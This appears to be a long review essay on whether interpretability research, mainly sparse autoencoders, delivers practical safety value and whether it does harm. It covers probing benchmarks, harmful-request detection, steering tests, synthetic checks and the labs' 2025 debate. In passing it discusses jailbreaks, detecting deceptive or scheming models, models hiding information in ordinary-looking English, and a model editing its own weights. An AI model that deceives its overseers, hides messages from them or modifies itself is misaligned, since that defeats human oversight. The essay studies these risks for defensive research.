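- **Imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data:** on eight datasets, they tested the probes on a different kind of text, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

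SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any level of scarcity or imbalance, although the engineer picked them for as many as 40 datasets. Validation scores predict test scores poorly when labels are wrong or the data has shifted, so for those conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

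The "living room" dataset shows one way that SAE probes failed on shifted data. The SAE entry described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on the original English texts. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The entry was closer to a detector for two English words than for the concept its description suggested.

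SAEs sometimes looked better until Kantamneni and colleagues improved the simpler methods they were compared with. In 2024, a team at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE-based classifiers on one dataset. That team used each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues' probes used only the activations at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted Anthropic's approach for SAE probes on 60 of their datasets, but kept ordinary probes limited to the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let ordinary probes learn which tokens to use.

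The researchers also used SAEs to check datasets for errors, with a similar result. One SAE entry seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset marked as correct. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. But an ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences, which made this less of a success for SAEs than it had first appeared. The SAE entry was still right considerably more often than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, since the probe had learned from the faulty labels, but the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences.

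These results are strong evidence that an engineer who can already train ordinary probes gains little from SAE probes, but weaker evidence about how well SAEs capture a model's concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every dataset, which probably suits ordinary probes better, since they can combine weak signals of a concept when a layer doesn't represent it cleanly. The researchers also acknowledge that even a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

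Across eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probes built on the newer ones performed slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deceptive alignment, they should already make something new possible. They tested SAEs on detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful, a task they chose because it matters to people outside the field. Users sometimes disguise such requests with jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's safeguards, and a useful detector has to work on jailbreaks its developers have never seen.

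The team trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless requests. The harmful ones included jailbreaks, and the harmless ones included requests that only look dangerous, such as asking how many words an alarming text contains. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE entry did much worse and couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 entries, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite for good SAEs. Giving the SAEs extra training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

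The team also trained ordinary probes on activations that an SAE had rebuilt, to see what the SAE lost. AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by about 0.05 on unfamiliar data, or 0.04 with the extra chat training. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild therefore seems to contain information that matters most on unfamiliar data.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. The test could only show whether an SAE probe came close to matching it. The team would have counted that as a good sign if the SAE probe worked differently enough from the ordinary one.

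The comparison was also a little unfair to SAEs, because the ordinary probe benefited from a data clean-up that SAEs had prompted. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the entries that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have got the right answers without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The researchers weren't sure they would have noticed the problem without SAEs.

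Smith and colleagues couldn't say why the SAEs had done worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not isolate it. Or the model may represent the right concepts while the SAE misses or distorts them, which a better SAE could fix. They suspected a mixture of causes. They were also no longer confident that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

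The team nevertheless decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. It cited several negative results, including Kantamneni and colleagues' study and others on steering and unlearning, and said that its own probing experiment alone would not have justified the decision. It planned to keep using SAEs as a tool, and thought that other people's work to understand and fix the flaws in SAEs was still valuable. But it no longer expected SAEs to transform the field, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It was more enthusiastic about linear probes, which it thought developers could already use to monitor frontier models cheaply for unsafe behaviour.

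### Steering a model

SAEs could still be useful for changing what a model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on two Gemma models. The team was mostly at Stanford and included Christopher Potts, who defends interpretability's practical record elsewhere.

They took 500 concepts at a time from existing descriptions of SAE entries and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. In the detection test, some of the texts without the concept used a related word in another sense, to catch methods that relied on the word alone. In the steering test, each method had to make a model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For example, if the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asked for a recipe, the answer had to be a fluent recipe that mentioned the bridge. Another language model graded each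 answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score, from 0 to 2, was low if the answer failed on any of these.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
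| SAE entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is one of the simplest methods. Researchers average the activations for texts with a concept and subtract the average for texts without it. The resulting direction beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but steered worse than SAEs.

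Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues picked each entry by how well it separated labelled examples, instead of by its description, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But choosing entries this way did not improve steering. And a classifier that only counted words, without looking inside any model, did almost as well at detection as the better-chosen entries, so detection was not a demanding test of what a model represents.

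Prompting beat sparse autoencoders at steering by a wide margin. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to mention a bridge more often, but it matters for safety, because a developer who suspects a model of pursuing hidden goals can't rely on it to follow instructions.

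Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, tried to improve the results of SAEs with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag questions by topic. If an entry was active on most posts tagged "baseball" and on few others, they labelled it "baseball". They discarded rare tags and entries that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept only the best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but prompting still did better.

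This improves on the original result, but the test was also easier. Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts before they knew which ones an SAE could steer, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their SAEs seemed to represent best. Casper made a similar objection to Anthropic's 2024 paper. The experiment shows that SAEs contain some entries that steer a model well and that people can find them with labelled data, but anyone with labelled data can also use it to fine-tune the model.

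### Good scores without the right features

These comparisons can't show whether an SAE has found the features a model uses, because nobody has a complete list of those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from a list of features they made themselves. None of the team worked at a frontier lab.

The researchers gave each of 3,200 features a random direction in a space of only 100 dimensions, so the features had to overlap, as the superposition hypothesis describes. About 20 features were active at a time. The most common appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 entries, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the features in both respects, which they couldn't have arranged for a real model. Finally,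 they checked which features had an SAE entry pointing in nearly the same direction.

All four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider a decent result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which uses a fixed number of entries for every sample, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

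A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has 110 features, and researchers run it on 10,000 texts. Ten common features each appear in 70 of the texts, and 100 rare ones each appear in three:

- The common features appear 10 × 70 = 700 times.
- The rare features appear 100 × 3 = 300 times.

If every appearance contributes equally to the activations and the features don't overlap, an SAE that finds only the ten common features will explain about 70% of the variation, despite finding only 9% of the features (10 of 110). If one of the other 100 is a feature for deceiving the user, a researcher who looks only at the 70% figure won't know it is missing.

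An SAE can also rebuild features that it hasn't found. An entry that points midway between two perpendicular features, such as "cat" and "tax", can explain half of the variation due to either one, although it represents neither. Such blends could be why, in a simpler version of the experiment where all the features were equally common, three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. One found only 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the failure isn't inevitable, but its drop to 43% with more realistic frequencies suggests that rare features are harder to recover.

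Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from real language models. They compared them with a version whose entries started in random directions and could move only a limited distance during training. This version did almost as well as ordinary SAEs on three standard measures:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict when entries respond | 0.90 | 0.87 |
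| How well a single entry detects a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly researchers can edit a fact the model recalls | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted version is less random than it sounds. Each entry could turn about 37 degrees from its starting direction, enough for up to 60% of its length to lie along something it had learned in training. When the team fixed the directions completely, the results were clearly worse on some measures. The share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6 in another. Still, completely random directions matched trained ones at detecting concepts in at least one comparison. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, one of them will often fit a concept by luck. (The dead salmon test randomises the model, whereas this one randomises part of the tool.)

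Smith and colleagues had already described another way an SAE could get a misleadingly good score. Most of its entries could each detect one particular pair of words, while a smaller number of incomprehensible entries did all the reconstruction. The average entry would then be easy to understand. Smith and colleagues recommended also giving more weight to entries that respond often, which would expose this problem but wouldn't reveal missing rare features.

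Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general. But their experiments make it harder to assume that newer designs will solve the problem. Smith and colleagues had called the Matryoshka SAE a hopeful recent sign because it reduced some known faults, including cases in which a specific entry covers part of what a general entry should represent. In the artificial experiment with realistic frequencies, the Matryoshka SAE was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features.

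### Finding what nobody was looking for

Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can find things that nobody was looking for. For those who value SAEs mainly for discovery, a test on detecting harmful intent or steering towards a chosen concept measures the wrong thing.

Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher, responded to Google DeepMind's post by arguing that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, is "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda agreed that finding unknown problems was still a promising use of SAEs. He said that most of their impressive applications involved discovery or suggesting hypotheses. He leaned towards thinking that this should be the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides.

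The question marks in Google DeepMind's data are a small example of such a discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found another while testing whether probes could distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. One useful entry responded mainly to full stops, which led them to notice that the AI-written texts were more likely to end with one. They later showed that an ordinary probe could have led them to the same pattern, because when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

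Using a probe instead takes more work, since descriptions of many SAE entries are already available online. A single probe also gives only one overall direction. An SAE can separate several patterns that contribute to the same result, so it might reveal the second or third most important pattern when a probe reveals only the first.

Both examples, however, are discoveries about datasets, while a safety researcher wants to discover something about the model. Smith and colleagues note that SAEs had mainly helped them learn about datasets. The artificial experiment is also more worrying for discovery than for detection. Someone who already knows what to look for can switch to a probe when the SAE has no suitable entry, but someone who is exploring won't know that anything is missing.

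Another researcher in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering methods, which can help with a first look at data but may leave things out or draw boundaries in strange places. Once someone has a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will probably test it better. He wasn't sure that SAEs were better even at suggesting hypotheses than black-box methods, which don't require training an expensive dictionary first. Searching for a hidden objective, as in Anthropic's auditing game, would be a fair way to compare the two.

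### What a strong baseline counts against

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with Nanda about what the probing results showed. Marks expected that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not help a probe much on unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better in new conditions when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is, in his view, a limitation of interpretability in general, which better SAEs would not fix.

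Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because attempts to use SAEs on other tasks had failed, their flaws had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to ordinary ones. The size of the gap suggested to him that SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, either because harmful intent wasn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

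A commenter defended SAEs on the first of these grounds. The model might have a concept that overlaps almost completely with harmful intent but differs from it in unusual cases. A linear probe would learn the researchers' concept, because their labels define it, while an SAE might correctly find the model's own. The commenter compared this to a general who commands foreign troops with a slightly different idea of honour, and who must study their idea to predict what they will do. On this view, a fairer test of SAEs would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a researcher's label for the request. This is a good suggestion, although a developer who wants to block harmful requests still needs to detect what the developer considers harmful.

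Marks accepted much of Nanda's evidence but thought that some of it reached further than SAEs. He distinguished between cases in roughly this way:

| Evidence | What Marks thought it counts against |
|---|---|
| SAEs rebuild activations poorly or have unclear entries | SAEs |
| Another interpretability method does the job as well | mostly SAEs |
| A method that involves no interpretability does the job as well or better | mostly interpretability as a whole |

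He put most linear probes in the last row. Studying the direction a probe has learned counts as interpretability, but only using the probe to sort requests does not. By this reasoning, Google DeepMind's result is worse news for the field than its team had suggested. Arthur Conmy, a member of that team, largely agreed. Conmy had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved mostly to other work on models' internals and on evaluations.

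Marks's reasoning is convincing for a single task. If a classifier can detect harmful requests almost perfectly, nobody needs to understand the model to detect them. But the conclusion about the whole field depends on which tasks researchers test, and Marks himself thought they had chosen badly. Interpretability's failures on tasks that never needed it don't show that it would fail when understanding the model is necessary.

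Marks thought the most valuable of those jobs was to oversee a model's reasoning when no available data can isolate the part that matters. Suppose a model always answers correctly in training, and its trainers always know the correct answers. The model may be reporting what it thinks is true, or what it thinks the trainers believe. Both produce the same answers, so the training data can't be used to train a probe to tell them apart. A researcher who could recognise the two mechanisms inside the model might be able to remove the wrong one. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to problems like this one.

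Marks's own evidence comes from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Profession and gender went together in its training data, so the classifier learned to use gender as a clue. Marks and his colleagues found the SAE entries related to gender and removed their influence, without needing data in which profession and gender varied separately. But deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that his method would work on harder problems, though he still thought it could solve some that almost no other technique could.

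One person asked whether such problems would arise in practice if developers put the same effort into better data instead of interpretability. They probably wouldn't for biographies, because anyone can collect examples of male nurses and female professors. Creating the data would be much harder for questions on which a model knows more than its trainers, since the trainers couldn't label the answers. None of these studies tested SAEs against a strong baseline on such a problem.

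Marks had never expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough and vague interpretability should be useful already. He agreed that the results gave people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety good reason to lower their expectations considerably.

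## The charge that interpretability research does harm

Segerie thought interpretability research might make AI more dangerous, as well as waste researchers' time. In a 2023 essay, he made five charges against it: that it gives people false confidence in a model's safety, serves as safety-washing, speeds up AI development, supports the idea of building dangerous systems first and aligning them afterwards, and draws too many junior researchers away from other work. He admitted that some of these charges also apply to other safety research, but thought they fitted interpretability particularly well.

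### False confidence in a model's safety

False confidence in how well researchers understand a model does harm only if it leads someone to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, such as releasing the model or relaxing a rule.

People overestimate how much they understand. Segerie recalled spending five hours on induction heads and coming away with a feeling of understanding that he later distrusted. In a more consequential case from 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem that AI models are black boxes. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, lists Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, and the programmer John Carmack among the signatories. Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should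 have known the claim was false. Carmack later called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the statement. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had said the same thing at a US Senate forum, conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. According to the article, neither the firm nor the signatories are known to have tried to correct the record with either government.

The firm didn't specify which advancements it meant, so it is hard to say how far interpretability researchers were responsible. In *EIS XIII*, Casper suggested that the way Anthropic promoted its research had led to the claim. One commenter called this unfair, since Anthropic's team had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Nanda agreed, and thought the firm was lying to governments rather than misled by Anthropic's hype. Casper accepted these points as "basically fair", but still wanted to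 know where such misconceptions came from. The dates also limit his argument, because the firm first made its claim months before Anthropic published its SAE paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Only earlier work, on much smaller models, could have influenced the claim.

It is also unclear whether any official believed the claim. In May 2024, Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, still described the black box as an "overarching" challenge that would change how people assess AI models. In February, a House of Lords committee had complained that the government was taking too narrow a view of AI safety. But SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) gives the reasons as international competition and neglected near-term risks, not a belief that researchers could now see inside the models.

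Genuine successes can also mislead people. In 2024, many language models claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When its researchers asked the Llama model which number was bigger, some of the most active neurons were associated with dates, the 11 September attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, and the model answered correctly.

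Yudkowsky saw the demonstration and applauded hard. He had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. But he noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of positions respond to is different from knowing everything that one of them means. An audience that remembered the repair without these qualifications would be left with false confidence.

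Interpretability can also reduce people's confidence. Segerie thought outreach was the best use he had found for it, partly because it can show people how strangely models fail and how little anyone knows about why they work. But he doubted this was its usual effect, because many people come away fascinated and keep building more capable models.

The record therefore supports the half of this charge that says influential people have claimed far more understanding than anyone has, but I know of no documented case in which a developer or government made a dangerous decision as a result. It would be strong evidence of harm if a developer released a model because an interpretability audit found nothing wrong, and the model then failed seriously. Researchers could test for harm without waiting for such a failure. They could give two groups of auditors the same behavioural test results for a set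 of models, some with planted flaws, and give only one group an interpretability report as well. If that group approved more of the flawed models, the report would have done harm.

### Safety-washing

A company engages in safety-washing if it gains trust from regulators, staff or the public for research that does little to make its models safer, even if every result it publishes is correct. Segerie felt that part of safety research exists to make capability research at the big labs look legitimate, though he didn't think this was unique to interpretability.

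Casper made the charge against one company. On the day Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, he wrote that he was beginning to worry that safety-washing might explain its recent interpretability research better than practical safety work did. He gave several reasons:

- The paper contained sweeping claims, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models".
- It left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, including the 2021 study of a BERT neuron.
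- Anthropic didn't submit such work to peer review, which normally catches problems of this kind.
- The company and its staff promoted each new paper with much the same announcements, and a *New York Times* article had appeared alongside this one.
- The team knew about the demand for practical tests against other methods, but hadn't met it.

These are good reasons to think that Anthropic oversold the paper, but weaker evidence about why it does the research. The team also wrote in the paper that its set of features was incomplete, and that it had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model was computing. Casper agreed that Olah and his colleagues had described the remaining work well. Olah told the *New York Times* that there were lots of other challenges, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

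One commenter defended eye-catching results as a way to build excitement about the field. A company that sincerely believed in interpretability and wanted to recruit would probably publicise it in much the same way as a company that wanted to look responsible, so we can't tell the two apart by their publicity alone. Andreessen Horowitz did use the supposed success of interpretability against people who wanted safety rules, but it is an investor and hadn't done the research.

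How a lab handles its failures is more informative. Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on SAEs and announced that it was doing less SAE research. A team whose job was to make the company look good would be unlikely to do that. This is evidence against the charge for that team, but it is only weak evidence about other labs.

In his later review, Segerie still leaned towards thinking he had been right, with a probability of 70–90%, and said the situation hadn't changed much. But that estimate covered both the safety-washing charge and his complaint that people overhype interpretability and judge it by easier standards than other research, and the complaint about hype has much better support. The claim that labs fund interpretability for safety-washing remains untested, and the best evidence would be internal documents about why a lab funds its interpretability team. The claim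 that the research has a safety-washing effect would gain support if a lab successfully cited it to avoid a safety requirement that the research did nothing to replace.

### Findings that speed up AI development

The charge that interpretability research does harm by making AI more capable holds only if researchers find something about how networks work that engineers can use, engineers wouldn't have found it soon anyway, and the danger from faster progress outweighs whatever the finding does for safety.

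There are documented cases of the first step. Segerie cited induction heads as evidence of harm, and Potts counts the designs that grew out of them, along with the work on word order, among interpretability's successes. Segerie's second example, the "logit lens", was less convincing. It is a technique for reading a model's provisional prediction of the next word from its middle layers. Engineers have used a very similar method to make models run faster by skipping the remaining layers once the prediction is settled. But the paper Segerie pointed to didn't cite the logit lens, so the idea may have been developed independently.

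Segerie expected developers to find more uses for interpretability than safety researchers would, because gains in speed and capability are much easier to measure than gains in safety. He also quoted Peter Barnett, who had been skeptical of this worry and knew of only two papers in which interpretability had advanced language models, both from the same lab. Most progress had come from increasing scale and tinkering with designs. But Barnett had heard an argument that tinkering would become too expensive as models grew, which might lead developers to turn to interpretability for ideas.

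How much this matters depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power used to train the best models quadruples every year. A finding that cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by 10% would let developers reach that level about four weeks sooner, and one that halved it would save six months. Either effect would be temporary if other engineers would have found the same improvement a year later.

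Segerie later decided that he had probably been wrong. He gave a 10–30% chance to his claim that successful interpretability could do harm by advancing capabilities, and less than 10% to his claim that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. By then he knew of another architecture that drew on an interpretability finding, but he didn't expect it to matter much, because more computing power generally beats clever designs. Interpretability also seemed better at removing abilities than adding them. Still, he wouldn't be very surprised if it led to a completely new approach that needed far less data.

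Interpretability could also lead to more powerful AI by helping models change themselves. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical model that learns something from an experiment or from users' feedback, uses interpretability research to work out which of its weights to adjust, and adjusts them. This would require much more precise editing than current tools allow. A model with access to its own weights could also use ordinary fine-tuning, which beat SAEs at steering in the test by Wu and colleagues. The worry becomes serious only if interpretability eventually lets a model make changes that ordinary training can't.

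Interpretability has therefore contributed to more capable models, but nobody has shown that the contribution was large or that it did more harm than good. Engineers could estimate the contribution by training otherwise identical models with and without the changes that came from interpretability, and comparing the computing power each needs to reach the same performance.

### Building first and aligning afterwards

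Near the end of his essay, Segerie wrote that perhaps his main problem with interpretability was that it implicitly supports a story in which people must build powerful, dangerous AI and then align it. He argued that "prevention is better than cure" and that developers should build systems that are safe by design or not build them at all. He wanted to wait a couple of decades before reconsidering.

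Ngo disagreed with this passage in particular. He argued that people need to understand what goes on inside systems to make them safe by design, so interpretability is part of prevention. He also strongly objected to arguments that people shouldn't do useful work because it will encourage others to do bad things. He accepted that such arguments can be right in theory, but said that in practice, holding out for something perfect often gets in the way of something good. Segerie replied that Ngo hadn't justified this criticism enough.

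Ngo's first point depends on what "by design" means. Segerie's example was cognitive emulation, in which a developer would build a powerful system from several weaker models that message one another in plain English. People could read the messages without knowing how each model works inside. This is an alternative to interpretability, but Segerie thought it would probably be an engineering nightmare and that people were unlikely ever to use it. One commenter pointed out that the models could hide information in ordinary-looking English. Segerie also accepted that interpretability might help explain a component model that turned out to be deceptive.

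Ngo's second point is a reasonable default, since almost any safety measure could encourage somebody to take more risks, but interpretability research could still have that effect. In another online exchange, a defender of interpretability argued that removing deliberate deception from models would let people safely work with more capable AI and use it to improve safety further. The defender also thought that showing sceptics a real threat would persuade them much more than speculation would, including on whether to stop building such systems. A critic answered that developers would treat the claim about removing deception as permission to build larger models, and would give up whatever safety margin they could justify losing.

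Neither of them had evidence about how developers would react. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares at least show that people can support interpretability without accepting building first. They argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, yet their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, describes them as "fans" of interpretability. They once told a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way, and they would still give that advice. But they had firm views before they saw the recent results, so they aren't the people such results would be most likely to sway.

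This charge is untested. A survey experiment could provide some evidence. It would show a recent interpretability success, described with its limitations, to a random half of a group of policymakers or AI engineers, then ask the whole group whether they would support a pause in AI development. If those who saw the result were less willing to pause, that would support Segerie's argument. Better evidence would come from a developer that changed its plans, in either direction, because of such a result.

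### Drawing junior researchers away from other work

According to Segerie's 2023 figures, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA were on interpretability, and the topic drew 3.12 times the usual turnout at Apart Research's technical hackathons. These figures show how popular the field was among beginners. That popularity did harm only if those people would otherwise have done something more valuable, and if their interest lasted beyond a student project.

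The ARENA organiser who objected to Segerie's reading doubted the first of these conditions, since he had chosen interpretability over finance himself. Participants had also told him that their views of interpretability had both improved and worsened during the course, while their views of technical safety research as a whole had improved more consistently. *ARENA 2.0*, the report on that round, lists mechanistic interpretability among the course's subjects, so the 14 projects may partly reflect what participants had just learned.

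Figures from MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, are harder to explain as a classroom effect, because its fellows spend months on research. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that cohort's presentations featured interpretability. A year later, MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share and gave more places to evaluations and to oversight and control, meaning ways to supervise AI systems and limit the damage they can do. Mentors had asked for 223 fellows in total, but the cohort had about 80, so a fellow who worked on interpretability took a place that could have gone to another kind of safety research.

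Segerie was pleased that ARENA and MATS had both diversified. But the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* still ranked interpretability among the three largest categories of technical safety work, both by staff and by number of organisations. About 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety that year, twice as many as in 2022. A large share of such a small field could still be the right one, so the ranking doesn't prove that too many people work on interpretability.

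People who start in interpretability may also learn things they can use elsewhere. One commenter on Segerie's essay thought the field offered good puzzles for people who want to practise technical work, and another thought it was almost the only area where juniors could be productive. But a mechanistic interpretability researcher has since said that, in his experience, people in the field tend to drift into increasingly esoteric problems and learn skills that mainly interest other interpretability researchers. Segerie saw harm even to those who never got in, because the interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to win and he thought some rejected applicants lost their motivation.

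Of the five charges, this one has the best evidence for its first step, though most of that evidence predates the changes at the training programmes. Whether interpretability research did harm depends on what people would have done instead. MATS is well placed to find out by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place in interpretability and comparing them with those who narrowly got one. If most of the rejected applicants did well in other safety research, interpretability was taking people from work they could have done. If most went into finance, it was mainly bringing new people into the field.

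## How the labs answered

In 2025, leading figures at the frontier labs disagreed in public about what interpretability could achieve. Amodei committed Anthropic to an ambitious goal with a deadline. Nanda argued that no method would be as reliable as people hoped, and his team at Google DeepMind changed direction. A researcher at OpenAI then defended the ambitious programme. Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun using interpretability tools to examine models before release, which is a more direct answer to the complaint that the field has no practical use.

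### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* described Anthropic's long-run aim as something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would use it much as doctors use an MRI, finding a problem, treating it with further training, and scanning again to see whether the treatment had worked. The ambition wasn't new, as Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) had presented the company's work on superposition as a foundation for larger goals.

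Amodei said Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan, even for very advanced AI, within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035). But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might arrive years after the systems it was meant to inspect. He called this a race, and he argued for controls on chip exports to China partly because, if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use some of that time to get interpretability ready.

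Amodei wanted the scan mainly because of deception. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist: the answer may be useful, but nobody should rely on it. Until someone can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, people have only theoretical arguments about the danger. Some find these compelling and others laughable, and Amodei sympathised with both groups. He also hoped that seeing inside a model might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of having to discover each one by trying it.

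Amodei's evidence is the field's rapid recent progress. Within a year, researchers had become able to identify millions of concepts in a model and trace the steps of its reasoning. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so those 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

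These figures measure how much researchers have found, not how reliably an inspector would catch a lie. Amodei gave no figure for that reliability, although his goal depends on it. He acknowledged that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, someone could still ask "So what?", and that there was a gap between the theory and its practical value. Casper had been complaining about that gap for two years. Amodei responded by describing an experiment in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw.

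### Nanda's lower expectations

Nanda replied the following month, in a personal capacity, with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He originally framed the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. When he read Amodei more closely, he found that Amodei hadn't made so strong a claim, so he corrected the post and apologised. He also rejected the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though he had once believed both claims.

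Nanda had given up the argument that people have to look inside models to catch deception. According to that argument, a sufficiently capable deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda thinks this applies an "isolated demand for rigor" to behavioural tests, because people who argue this way are right about the tests' flaws but assume that interpretability has none as serious. Interpretability researchers' best tools make errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. The researchers also have no correct answer to check an explanation against, and they don't know how to show that deception is absent.

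In the post's summary, Nanda wrote that he didn't expect existing research paradigms to produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". A commenter asked about representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and pointed out that linear probes had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy in one study. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

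He wanted developers to combine many imperfect methods. They could set traps to reveal a model's intentions, fine-tune it to be more forthcoming, read its chain of thought, and use interpretability as one more layer. He thought interpretability would be worth the investment even if it did nothing to make superintelligence safer, provided it helped with the powerful but less capable systems that come first.

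A researcher who works on AI control agreed with most of the post but thought Nanda relied too heavily on the chain of thought, because the models that people most need to control may reason in a form nobody can read. The researcher also pointed out that developers might need to convince others that a model is deceptive, or to use a model safely after learning that it is scheming, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either.

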